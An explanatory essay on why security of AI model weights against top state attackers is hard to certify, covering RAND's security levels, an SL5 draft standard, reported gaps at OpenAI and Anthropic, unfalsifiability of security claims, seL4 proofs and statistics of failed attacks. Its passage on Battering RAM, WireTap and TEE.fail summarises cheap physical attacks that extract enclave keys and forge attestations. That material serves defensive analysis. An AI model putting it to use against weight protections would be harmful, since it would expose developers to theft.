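# Why resistance to the most capable attackers is so hard to certify

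## What would it mean to certify that a developer can resist the most capable attackers?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private. Lawmakers and customers now ask for proof that thieves cannot reach those weights, and the companies' own policies call for it too. The most formal kind of proof is a certificate, in which an independent body runs a defined test and states that an organisation meets a stated requirement. Many such certificates exist for ordinary business security. Certification is hard when the attacker is the intelligence service of a powerful state that wants one particular model and assigns its best people to steal it.

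A state has good reasons to want a copy of a model's weights. Training is the expensive step, and a thief avoids paying for it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs to know the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The developer's monitoring and usage limits do not apply to a stolen copy.

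Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), who drafted the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, add a motive for attack that matters mostly to governments. Once a laboratory comes close to automating AI research, its models are worth more for doing research than as products, and rival states have strong incentives to acquire them or keep them from others. Theft is also permanent, and RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

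### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND's 2024 report introduced the two scales that companies, officials and journalists now use. One sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. The other sorts defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each corresponding to the attacker class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research know-how, reprints the attacker definitions in full.

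| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for the operation | RAND's wording for the matching level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OC1: amateurs | One person with some professional skill, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
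| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |

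The steps between classes are uneven. Between OC4 and OC5, the team grows tenfold and the budget a hundredfold. Even the budget understates the gap, because a top-tier attacker also draws on infrastructure and access that its government has built up over decades. OC3 includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, who have far less money and skill but may already be senior members of the research team. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same, though the measures overlap only in part.

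These are classes of operation, and a single state can mount more than one kind. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A promise to resist "state hackers" is therefore ambiguous, since it could mean SL4 or SL5. The level a developer needs depends on how badly a particular government wants the model, which the developer does not know.

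RAND claims less for SL5 than for the other levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" them. The SL5 wording is weaker in two ways, because "plausibly" is weaker than "likely" and because it describes a claim about the system, not the system itself. Read strictly, a system could meet this description and still fall to the first serious operation against it, provided that reasonable people had found the claim credible beforehand.

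Other descriptions of SL5 are looser. Earlier in the same chapter, RAND describes it as a system that is protected from top-priority operations, omitting "plausibly" and "most". Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such operations, omitting "be claimed". Their organisation, the SL5 Task Force, is a non-profit project that brings together security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives the goal as security "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors". Anyone who wanted to certify SL5 would first have to choose one of these descriptions, because they set different standards.

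The word "likely" in RAND's definition of SL4 doesn't specify how many operations it covers. RAND told the experts rating attacks to judge a single operation, and noted that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defence stops any given OC4 operation 95 percent of the time, which most people would accept as "likely". If the developer faces twenty independent operations over some years, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. A thief needs to copy the weights only once, so this developer would probably have them stolen despite meeting RAND's definition of SL4 throughout.

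### Defined by outcome, specified by controls

A developer might offer two kinds of evidence. Control-based assurance is evidence that listed security controls (an access rule, a monitoring system, a locked room) exist and operate. Outcome-based assurance is evidence that a given attacker would fail. RAND defines each of its security levels by an outcome, but what it calls a benchmark is a list of controls.

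The lists are cumulative. SL1 includes familiar measures such as multi-factor authentication and an access log. SL3 adds software interfaces that let staff use the weights but make copying difficult, a programme against insider threats, and two independent layers of security. SL4 calls for four such layers and for hardware that physically limits how fast data can leave. SL5 calls for eight layers and for keeping weights that are not in production use on a network isolated from the outside world. The lists also include some existing compliance regimes. SL4 includes the US government's FedRAMP High standard for cloud services, and SL5 includes protection equivalent to that of Top Secret compartmented information.

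To get from the outcome to the list, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 attack vectors, or routes by which someone could get closer to the weights. The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each attacker class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND (2024) wrote in the study's press release that an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance. A control entered the benchmark at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route that the control blocks. The researchers adjusted the result over several rounds of comment from the experts.

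The scores assume a victim with roughly SL1 protection, that of an average technology company. (For a route that consists of beating a specific defence, RAND assumed that defence was present.) They therefore indicate which routes a top-tier attacker could use against an ordinary firm, and so which routes need stronger defences. They don't estimate how often the same attacker would succeed once the whole SL5 list was in place. A certificate would have to rest on that assessment, which is a matter of expert judgement.

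The experts largely agreed on the lists of controls for SL1 and SL2 and disagreed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, RAND reports opinions ranging from the view that the SL3 list already suffices against every attacker to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Informed people would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the same controls would work. An auditor can count the eight layers of security on the SL5 list, but it is harder to check whether they are independent of one another against an attacker who knows of flaws that nobody else does.

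In its 2024 report, RAND called its benchmarks "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", offered for information, and in the press release it repeated that nobody should treat them as requirements. It worried that an overly prescriptive framework can draw a developer's attention from its own needs to the checklist. It also said that SL5 was "currently not possible", because several of the listed measures did not exist yet, and that full SL5 would probably need help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attach much the same disclaimer to their levels for research know-how.

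Both ends of the problem have since moved closer to something an auditor could use, though at very different speeds. In August 2026 RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, which it describes as a standardised framework. Its 262 controls are adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND rates as highly feasible, and RAND designed them so that a developer can put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. This is an advance on 2024, because two auditors working from the same catalogue should reach roughly the same findings. But the framework is still control-based, so it does not cover an attacker who uses a 32nd vector. The inference from "all 262 controls operate" to "criminal syndicates and insiders will likely fail" depends on the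 31 vectors being the ones that matter.

The draft for SL5 by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026) also builds on Special Publication 800-53, but it covers only the measures with long lead times, which a developer has to plan years ahead if it wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. These include buildings shielded against electromagnetic leakage and chips with security features that manufacturers must design in before production. Two people must be present whenever anyone is in the most sensitive rooms. A physical cap on outgoing bandwidth where machines hold the weights is supposed to prevent theft even if everything else has failed. This cap is attractive because it comes closer to an outcome than most controls do. The weights of a large model run to terabytes, so anyone who knows the bandwidth can work out how long they would take to leak.

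Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 requires many other controls, which they leave to later versions. They also list open questions, some of them fundamental. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect data that an adversary has doctored to sabotage an AI system, or whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand attacks by a state. By their account, even a developer that implemented every control in the draft could not claim to be at SL5.

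### What a certificate would need

A certificate needs a claim, a test of the claim, a pass mark, a scope and an expiry date. In an invented example, a named laboratory certifies that Developer X's storage of Model Y withstands outside attackers of class OC3. The laboratory bases this on an exercise in which ten professionals, with three months, $1 million and no prior access, tried to obtain the weights from two named data centres. The pass mark was that they obtained neither the weights nor any credential that unlocks them. The certificate lapses after twelve months, or sooner if Developer X changes the storage system. People could dispute such a certificate, but a buyer or regulator would know what was being claimed and when to stop relying on it.

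| Element | SL3 | SL5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Present, though "likely" has no number attached | Present in a weak form: a plausible claim of resistance |
| Test | Auditors can check the controls, and a hired team can imitate an OC3 attacker | Auditors could check the draft controls; no hired team matches an OC5 operation |
| Pass mark | Natural for the controls (all of them operate); missing for the outcome | Missing, since the list of controls is unfinished |
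| Scope | Theft of weights by syndicates and insiders | Disputed: weights only, or much more |
| Expiry date | None in RAND's definition | None in RAND's definition |

SL3 could therefore be certified in the ordinary sense, as long as everyone understands that the certificate attests that controls are in place. RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3 already includes attack exercises by an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and a brief that covers insiders. The benchmark requires a developer to hold the exercise but doesn't define a passing result.

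Deciding what a certificate should cover is harder than it sounds. RAND's levels cover only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of models, the data that goes into and comes out of them, and research software. Some of their building requirements depend on whether the developer is worried about theft alone or also about sabotage. Two developers could therefore both say "SL5" and mean protecting different assets against different harms, in buildings that meet different requirements. A certificate would also have to specify whose premises it covers. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection, and one of them is a separate organisation running the model on its own machines.

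Certification also requires an independent body. The draft adapts its rules for secure rooms from those of the US intelligence community, but it makes the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager the accreditation authority and replaces the government clearance with an internal one. That may be the best a private organisation can do, and the draft says so about personnel vetting. But accreditation by the developer's own officer, however careful, is a self-declaration rather than a certification.

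RAND cautioned that its feasibility scores describe the present and that some could change substantially. For the top class, a certificate's expiry date would have to be based on an estimate of how fast the world's best attackers improve.

### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3. The report cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its requests for comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, a Hindustan Times article by Sehjal Gupta, includes the only assessment attributed to a named person. It comes from Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and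 has researched how the two companies protect themselves. She said that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below the level needed against a state such as China.

The report is probably right about the broad picture, since nothing the companies have published contradicts it. But its rating is only a claim, because neither news account names the assessors, the method, the systems they looked at or the date of the assessment. The phrase "at or just below" also leaves open whether the companies meet the level, which a certificate would have to settle. The story got some of its force from its timing. US officials had just disclosed that the two companies had developed software able to break some encryption standards, and the US National Security Agency called the discoveries a significant threat, though not an immediate and widespread one. Models that can do this are a more valuable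 target for a foreign intelligence service than they were a year earlier.

In its risk report of August 2026, as Gupta summarises it, Anthropic had already acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers with advanced methods. The company said it was investing in stronger protections and did not believe any leading AI developer had yet reached the required level. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, describes the ten controls listed in the report's appendix on weight security, which include limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by a second person for access to weights, and hardware security keys. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten but blacked out the caveats and did not indicate which six controls they applied to. The company also expects the problem to get harder, partly because new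 computing capacity keeps arriving at providers whose own security is uneven, and partly because each legitimate or semi-legitimate way of extracting a model's abilities that it closes off makes plain theft more attractive.

The redactions are defensible, since a list of known weaknesses would help attackers, but they also keep outsiders from knowing which of the ten controls to discount. The company's admission that its controls are insufficient is easier to believe than a claim that they were enough, because the company has no obvious motive to make it up.

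Anthropic once claimed that its security was sufficient for a lower standard. The company uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), separate from RAND's. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with the release of Claude Opus 4, committed Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". This commitment describes an outcome, but most of the evidence for it described security measures: more than 100 new controls, 5.2 percent of employees in security or related roles against a target of 5 to 10 percent, and certificates for general information-security standards such as ISO 27001. Anthropic also cited simulated attacks by outside testers. It wrote that it was not declaring "total assurance" against the threats it had in mind.

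What a certification means depends largely on which attackers it covers. Anthropic included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees, along with state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. It explained that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to those attackers' ability to do harm. That reason makes sense for weapons, which a state can build without help, but it is much weaker for a state that wants the model for its research or commercial value.

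Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, but a footnote excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. RAND's OC3 class includes insiders with significant access. A developer could therefore honestly meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which fits what the Financial Times reported a year and a half later.

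People argued publicly over whether Anthropic had met even its own wording. One critic's argument started from that footnote. Anthropic's models also run on partner companies' machines, and some people at those companies may have authorised access to the weights. On the critic's reading, the wording counts all of them as sophisticated insiders and so excludes them from the threat model, although they work for other firms with their own interests. The critic estimated that there were hundreds of them, then allowed that there might be only tens, since it was unclear whom Anthropic counted as authorised.

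Someone replying from Anthropic's side wrote that, as far as they knew, the company was highly protected against everyone in scope, including partner staff who can physically touch the machines but are not authorised to access the weights. They added that the judgement was not theirs to make and that they did not know every detail of how the company had vetted its partners' controls. The critic still thought the claim was unlikely to be true and did not know how to take the matter further.

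Both sides were reading the same text, and neither alleged a theft. They disagreed about who counts as an attacker and what happens inside other companies' data centres. The words "highly" and "most" were also vague. "Most attackers" could mean most by number, in which case stopping the amateurs would nearly suffice, or most of those who could do serious damage. An audit of the partners would have settled the question about controls, but it is less obvious what could have settled the rest. A theft by one criminal gang would not have refuted the promise of protection against most attempts, and a year with no known theft would not have confirmed it.

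## Can any test or observation show that a system is secure?

Neither a theft nor a year without one would have settled the argument over Anthropic's wording, partly because the wording was vague and partly because of a problem that affects every claim of security, however carefully worded. Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a single break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation shows that a system is secure. A system with no known flaws may still have some that nobody has found.

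A good security record can be weak evidence that a system is secure. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) describes how one man, Manfred Paul, broke into Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge at the 2024 hacking contest Pwn2Own. About 3.5 billion people used Chrome, and its maker, Google, had an in-house team of attackers reputed to be the best in the world. The day before the contest, all that scrutiny would have looked like strong evidence that Chrome was safe.

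### Why nobody can refute "you need this measure"

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, starts from the fact that calling a system secure is a claim about the future. If someone predicts a break-in without giving a date, a break-in would prove them right, but nothing can prove them wrong, because it may still happen later. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that does not disprove a prediction that a thief will eventually guess it.

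A break-in shows that a system has not stayed safe, but no observation can show that a system always will, because that would require seeing the whole future. Calling a measure necessary means that every system that will stay safe has it. Refuting that claim would require identifying a system that will stay safe without the measure, so no observation can refute it.

A claim that a measure is sufficient, by contrast, means that every system with the measure is safe, so one break-in at such a system refutes it. Herley adds that the same evidence seems to support both this claim and the claim that the measure is necessary. If nobody with a 40-character random password has had it guessed, that fits "such passwords are enough" and "only such passwords are enough" equally well, so people can move from one claim to the other without any fact contradicting them.

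Defenders of a measure often make the milder claim that it improves security. Herley found this no easier to refute unless they also say when the improvement should show. If firms with and without the measure suffer about the same number of break-ins, its defenders can still say that it is a back-up that matters only when other defenses fail, that attackers have an easier way in for now, or that the attack is too rare for the comparison to detect a difference. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years. These explanations are all reasonable, and they apply particularly well to model weights. Most of the eight layers on RAND's SL5 list are back-ups by design, and too few companies hold weights that a top-tier attacker would want for anyone to compare them statistically.

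Herley concludes that security requirements accumulate. A new attack, or just a plausible idea for one, is a reason to add a measure, but no observation is a reason to remove one, so mistaken measures remain. People can rank the measures only by judging which assumptions seem more plausible. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed greatly about which advice to ordinary users mattered most.

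A list can even grow until nobody can follow it. Using a different password for every account is sufficient to stop a breach at one account from spreading to the others. Someone with 100 accounts and a 40-bit random password for each would have to memorise 4,525 random bits, as much as the first 1,362 places of pi. (The total exceeds 100 × 40 because the user must also remember which password goes with which account.)

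RAND's cumulative lists have the same tendency. If a top-tier attacker robbed a developer that had the full SL3 list, the experts who thought that list sufficient against everyone would be proved wrong, but the absence of a theft would not show that the extra SL5 controls were unnecessary. RAND did not claim that they were necessary, but a legislature that copied the SL5 list into law would be claiming that.

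Herley's ratchet is a little too strong as a prediction of what institutions do, because researchers can test the reason behind a rule even when they can't test the rule. Sites long demanded digits and symbols in passwords on the assumption that users would then choose something close to random. Herley and van Oorschot report in their 2017 survey of security research, *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, that hardly anyone checked this for three decades after 1978. When researchers did check, partly with data on 70 million Yahoo passwords, they found the assumption was false. So evidence can lead institutions to drop a measure, at least where there is plenty of data. The assumptions behind the SL5 controls concern a few secret organisations that publish no data.

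### Which claim an SL5 certificate makes

An SL5 certificate would state that a developer's measures are enough to make a top-tier attacker fail, so a theft could refute it. But most thefts would not refute a certificate that used RAND's hedged wording. Someone also has to notice the theft. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens. That assumption fails if a thief copies the weights without being detected.

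Whether a theft refutes a security certificate also depends on who the thief was. A developer with an SL3 certificate can say that the attacker must have been stronger than OC3. A developer with a plain SL5 certificate, one that omits the "most" in RAND's definition, cannot say this because there is no class above OC5, so any theft would refute the certificate. This makes the SL5 claim the easiest of the five to refute, though it is also the hardest to support.

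Auditors may prefer to certify that a system meets a set of defined goals, because they can observe whether it does. Herley accepts that this removes part of the difficulty. However, meeting the goals doesn't guarantee that the system is secure, because an attacker can use a method that the people who set the goals had not considered. They then have to add a goal to cover that method, so the list grows. Control-based assurance has the same weakness.

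### Claims that events can test

One reply to Herley is to state a security claim so that it could be shown false. *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) distinguishes three meanings of security. A secure system may be one that withstands the attacks that actually occur during a fixed period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an attacker with specified powers. Non-experts tend to assume the second meaning, and Herley's argument fully applies to it.

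If a security claim has a deadline, such as "Nobody will steal these weights within twelve months," people can check it once the deadline passes, provided that they would notice a theft. By then, however, the customer has already relied on it for a year. A claim that specifies the attacker's powers is more useful to a certifier, who can hire people with those powers to try to steal the weights.

Herley similarly wants anyone who recommends a security measure to state the conditions under which it should make a visible difference. In the IEEE interview *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), he suggested that managers try to describe the evidence that would convince them they were wrong. He also warned against vague conditions such as "a sufficiently motivated attacker", because nobody can show that a given attacker was motivated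 enough.

RAND's description of OC3 is fairly precise by this standard, since a certifier can hire a team of the stated size for the stated time and budget. Its description of OC5 is partly open-ended, because no outsider can specify what specialists years ahead of public knowledge can do. Stating the attacker's powers therefore works much better for SL3 than for SL5.

Another reply is that a system can be certified without certainty that it is secure. Herley and van Oorschot hold that no one can rigorously prove a real system invulnerable, but they put the most trust in claims that have survived determined attempts to refute them. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it.

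An example with invented numbers shows why severity matters. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system can withstand a certain attacker, and that any system that can will pass the test. If the test exposes 80 percent of weak systems, a pass raises the evaluator's confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 83 percent. If it exposes only 10 percent of them, the same result raises it to about 53 percent.

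This reply is sound, but it requires the evaluator to know roughly how many weak systems the test would expose, and nobody knows that for attackers whose methods are secret. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledge a related problem in the philosophy of science, where it is still hard to say how much confidence a theory gains by surviving a test. They also reject the idea that intelligent opponents exempt security from ordinary scientific standards, since biologists cope with pathogens that evolve. But unlike a pathogen, an attacker can study the test and hold back until it is over, which is one reason a run of failed attacks is poor evidence about the next one.

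Böhme accepts that guarantees will fail and proposes to learn from each failure. In his method, vulnerability-guided hardening, a team applies a protective technique to a system and then looks for evidence that the system is still insecure, for instance by paying outsiders to report flaws. When the team finds a flaw, it repairs the system, works out why the technique missed the flaw, and improves the technique to catch the most general version of the problem before searching again.

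The method uses Herley's asymmetry, since refutations are the one kind of evidence reliably available in security. Its weakness against a top-tier attacker is that it depends on someone sharing the refutation. Böhme acknowledges that without an incentive to develop and report attacks, nobody learns how insecure a system is. A contest winner gets a prize for disclosing a flaw, but an intelligence service that disclosed one would lose a working attack. Claims about SL5 would therefore improve mostly in response to attacks by people less capable than those SL5 is meant to withstand.

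### What a mathematical proof guarantees

No observation can show that a break-in is impossible, though a proof might. The best-known attempt concerns seL4, a microkernel, the small core program of an operating system that controls what other programs may access. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) produced a computer-checked proof that its C code does exactly what its specification says. They called complete verification of this kind the only known way to guarantee that a system has no programming errors. Böhme reports 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. Researchers later proved that, under a given security policy, the kernel keeps one program's secrets from another.

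A proof is much stronger evidence than any test, because it can show that there are no bugs, while a test can only reveal them. But every proof starts from assumptions, and *What the Proofs Assume* lists those made for the seL4 kernel. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of low-level code on one processor family are correct, as are 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that any devices able to write directly to memory don't misbehave. The proof of secrecy doesn't cover timing channels, through which a secret leaks by affecting how long an operation takes.

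The timing assumption proved important in 2018, when researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the timing traces processors leave when they run ahead on guesses. Böhme writes that Spectre violated seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. The seL4 project says the proof never covered timing, so its conclusion still holds for the channels in the model. These statements are compatible because the theorem about the model remained true even though a real computer running seL4 could leak secrets.

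Murray and van Oorschot compare such lists of assumptions to the fine print of an insurance policy. In February 2018 they found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's FAQ explained why the proofs did not guarantee this. The fine print is also hard to read. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it, and few buyers of a certified product would spend that long.

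Proofs are becoming easier to produce. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes encryption code for which AI agents did most of the proof work, and a separate program rechecks the results so that nobody has to trust the agents. People still have to review whether the formal specification matches the published standard, and the proofs do not cover leaks through side channels such as timing. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) describes a system built on seL4 whose running version includes unverified start-up code and device drivers, so it is not the fully verified kernel. Easier proofs will shrink the part of a system left to doubt, but they don't test the assumptions behind them.

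Shrinking the part that rests on assumptions is still very useful. Herley and van Oorschot write that a formal guarantee "concentrates doubt on the assumptions". Their example is Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key. It was reported to have been compromised by a top-tier attacker, the US National Security Agency. Because the method rests on a few well-understood assumptions, researchers could work out where the weakness in its implementation probably lay. For a developer guarding model weights, a verified kernel would shift much of the worry from software to hardware and the people with access to it.

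### When the attacker can touch the machine

Chip makers sell a security guarantee that relies heavily on hardware enclaves, also called trusted execution environments. An enclave is a protected area of a chip that encrypts the memory it uses. It can also sign an attestation, which is evidence that it ran the code the customer wanted. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* says modern enclaves are meant to protect data even when attackers fully control the host machine. An AI developer could use enclaves to run a model in another company's data centre without letting that company's staff read the weights.

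In the autumn of 2025, researchers defeated these protections three times with cheap equipment. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) credits the Battering RAM attack to KU Leuven and Birmingham, and the WireTap attack to Georgia Tech and Purdue. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, Battering RAM let attackers read and alter data inside Intel enclaves and plant undetected backdoors in virtual machines that AMD's chips were supposed to protect. WireTap yielded the keys needed to forge an Intel enclave's reports. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts the cost of Battering RAM at under $50 and that of WireTap at roughly $1,000.

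The WireTap researchers' next attack, TEE.fail, worked on newer servers and used equipment costing under $1,000. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as saying they extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. With those keys they could also defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips and run AI workloads without it. A developer that relies on an attestation when releasing weights to a partner's data centre could therefore be sending them to an unprotected machine.

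These attacks need physical access, and TEE.fail also needs control of the machine's operating system, so not everyone who can afford the equipment could carry them out. The equipment fits within the $1,000 budget that RAND gives to OC1, its class of amateurs. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM team had in mind as attackers rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians, police, and anyone who could interfere with memory modules during manufacture or shipping. A top-tier attacker could recruit or imitate any of them.

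The manufacturers replied that physical attacks were out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research did not change the company's earlier position. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to cover. SecurityWeek also describes the technology as meant to protect data even from malicious insiders.

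Intel's position is consistent, and Herley asks for stated exclusions like this one. But the exclusion removes much of the protection a developer wants from an enclave, because staff at a partner's data centre can touch the machines. A certifier who relies on enclaves therefore has to name another control that keeps attackers away from the hardware, such as the SL5 draft's rule that two people must be present in the most sensitive rooms. The certifier then needs evidence, which no chip maker can supply, that those two people will not cooperate with the thief.

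A certifier can still make a claim that events could refute, such as that no OC3 attacker without physical access will obtain a developer's weights before the end of next year. The certificate should specify in advance who has to show that an unidentified thief was stronger than OC3 or had physical access, so that the developer can't explain away a theft afterwards. If no theft occurs by the deadline, the claim has not been refuted, but the same would be true of a much weaker system that no OC3 attacker happened to target.

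## Why do past attacks that failed say little about the next one?

A log of failed attacks is weak evidence that the next one will fail. If every airbag in a test batch inflates, the maker can work out how unreliable the untested ones could plausibly be, but that calculation assumes that the trials resemble one another and resemble later use. These assumptions hold tolerably well for accidents but not for attacks.

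### Certifying a system that nobody attacks

Suppose a device has the same unknown probability p of failing on each use, independent of its other uses. It passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This is small when p is large, so a perfect run is evidence against large values of p. By convention, engineers rule out any value that would produce such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), at 95 percent confidence.

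If a device passes all ten tests, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 26 percent. This is a weak result, because a device that fails a quarter of the time would still pass all ten tests about once in eighteen tries. It takes 59 passes without a failure to bring the limit under 5 percent.

The table applies the formula to break-ins, treating each complete operation against a developer as one trial. The costs are illustrative and use the top of RAND's budget range for each attacker class.

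| Failed operations in a row | Upper limit on the chance that the next succeeds | Cost at OC3 ($1 million each) | Cost at OC5 ($1 billion each) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | $1 million | $1 billion |
| 10 | 26% | $10 million | $10 billion |
| 59 | just under 5% | $59 million | $59 billion |
| 299 | just under 1% | $299 million | $299 billion |

A single failed operation rules out almost no success rate for the next one. Showing that syndicates succeed at most 5 percent of the time would be expensive but conceivable. The same can't be shown for top-tier (OC5) attackers, because RAND's estimate allows for only a handful of their operations a year against all targets.

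Reliability engineers met this problem even without attackers. The most often quoted target for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this is reasonable because it leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with about a one in ten chance of a single such failure over 30 years. They then ask how anyone could show that software meets the target. For an observer with no prior opinion, they calculate that a program with T hours of failure-free operation has a probability of T / (T + t) of lasting another t hours. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. For an even chance of lasting another billion hours, someone would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about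 114,000 years.

An observer who starts with an opinion can claim more, but only by assuming most of the answer. In one of their examples, a tester can test for only 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing. The tester essentially has to believe that claim before the test begins. For SL5, any feasible number of failed attacks would likewise leave RAND's divided experts with roughly the opinions they started with.

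Fixing faults as they appear helps less and less over time. Littlewood and Strigini followed the testing of one command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, its total running time rose nearly twelvefold, but its mean time to failure rose only 3.7-fold. Engineers find and remove the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the rare ones. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

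The civil aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical target for software errors, because no available method could support one, and asks for good practice and documentation instead. IEC 61508, a later international safety standard, contains a similar admission about proving very high reliability by statistical testing, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. Aviation therefore came to rely on control-based assurance even though its software only had to survive accidents. Attackers make the problem harder, partly because a flaw that would surface by chance once in 5,000 years is usable on the day someone finds it.

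### When somebody chooses the next trial

Suppose a network has 1,000 possible routes in, and only one is open. A tester who tries 59 of them at random will miss the open one 94 percent of the time. The developer can then correctly report that a randomly chosen attack succeeds less than 5 percent of the time, since the true figure is 0.1 percent. An intruder who knows which route is open will get in every time. The 59 tests are sound evidence about how often random attacks succeed, but they can't predict the result of the next attack, because the intruder won't choose a route at random.

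Reliability engineers assume that a program's pattern of use is fixed, so they can test it on a sample of inputs and expect future inputs to be similar. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues examine how far this approach applies to security and argue that attacks follow no such fixed pattern. An attacker starts with whatever seems likeliest to work for the least effort, abandons it if it fails, and may later invent attacks that neither side had imagined at the start.

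Failure can also help the attacker. Their example is an intruder who guesses a password from a finite list and never repeats a guess. With a list of 1,000, the first guess has a 0.1 percent chance of working. After 900 wrong guesses the next one has a 1 percent chance, and after 999 it is certain to work. By the zero-failure formula, 900 failures would be strong evidence that the next attempt will fail too, yet here each failure makes success more likely. The intruder could also sell the list of failed guesses to someone else. A real system may have no weakness that an attacker could exploit, so failed attacks on it are also some evidence of strength. Whether that evidence outweighs what the attacker has learned depends on the case, and the number of failures isn't enough to tell.

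Much of the learning happens where the defender can't see it. Littlewood and colleagues note that an attacker may study a system offline, or practise on a different one altogether. A state that wants to get past a commercial firewall can buy the same model, try a thousand attacks on it in its own laboratory, and use only the one that worked. The defender's log would then show no failures from that state at all. The failures in the log come disproportionately from people who didn't rehearse, which makes them a poor sample of the attackers a developer worries about most. (The log will also omit any break-in that nobody noticed.)

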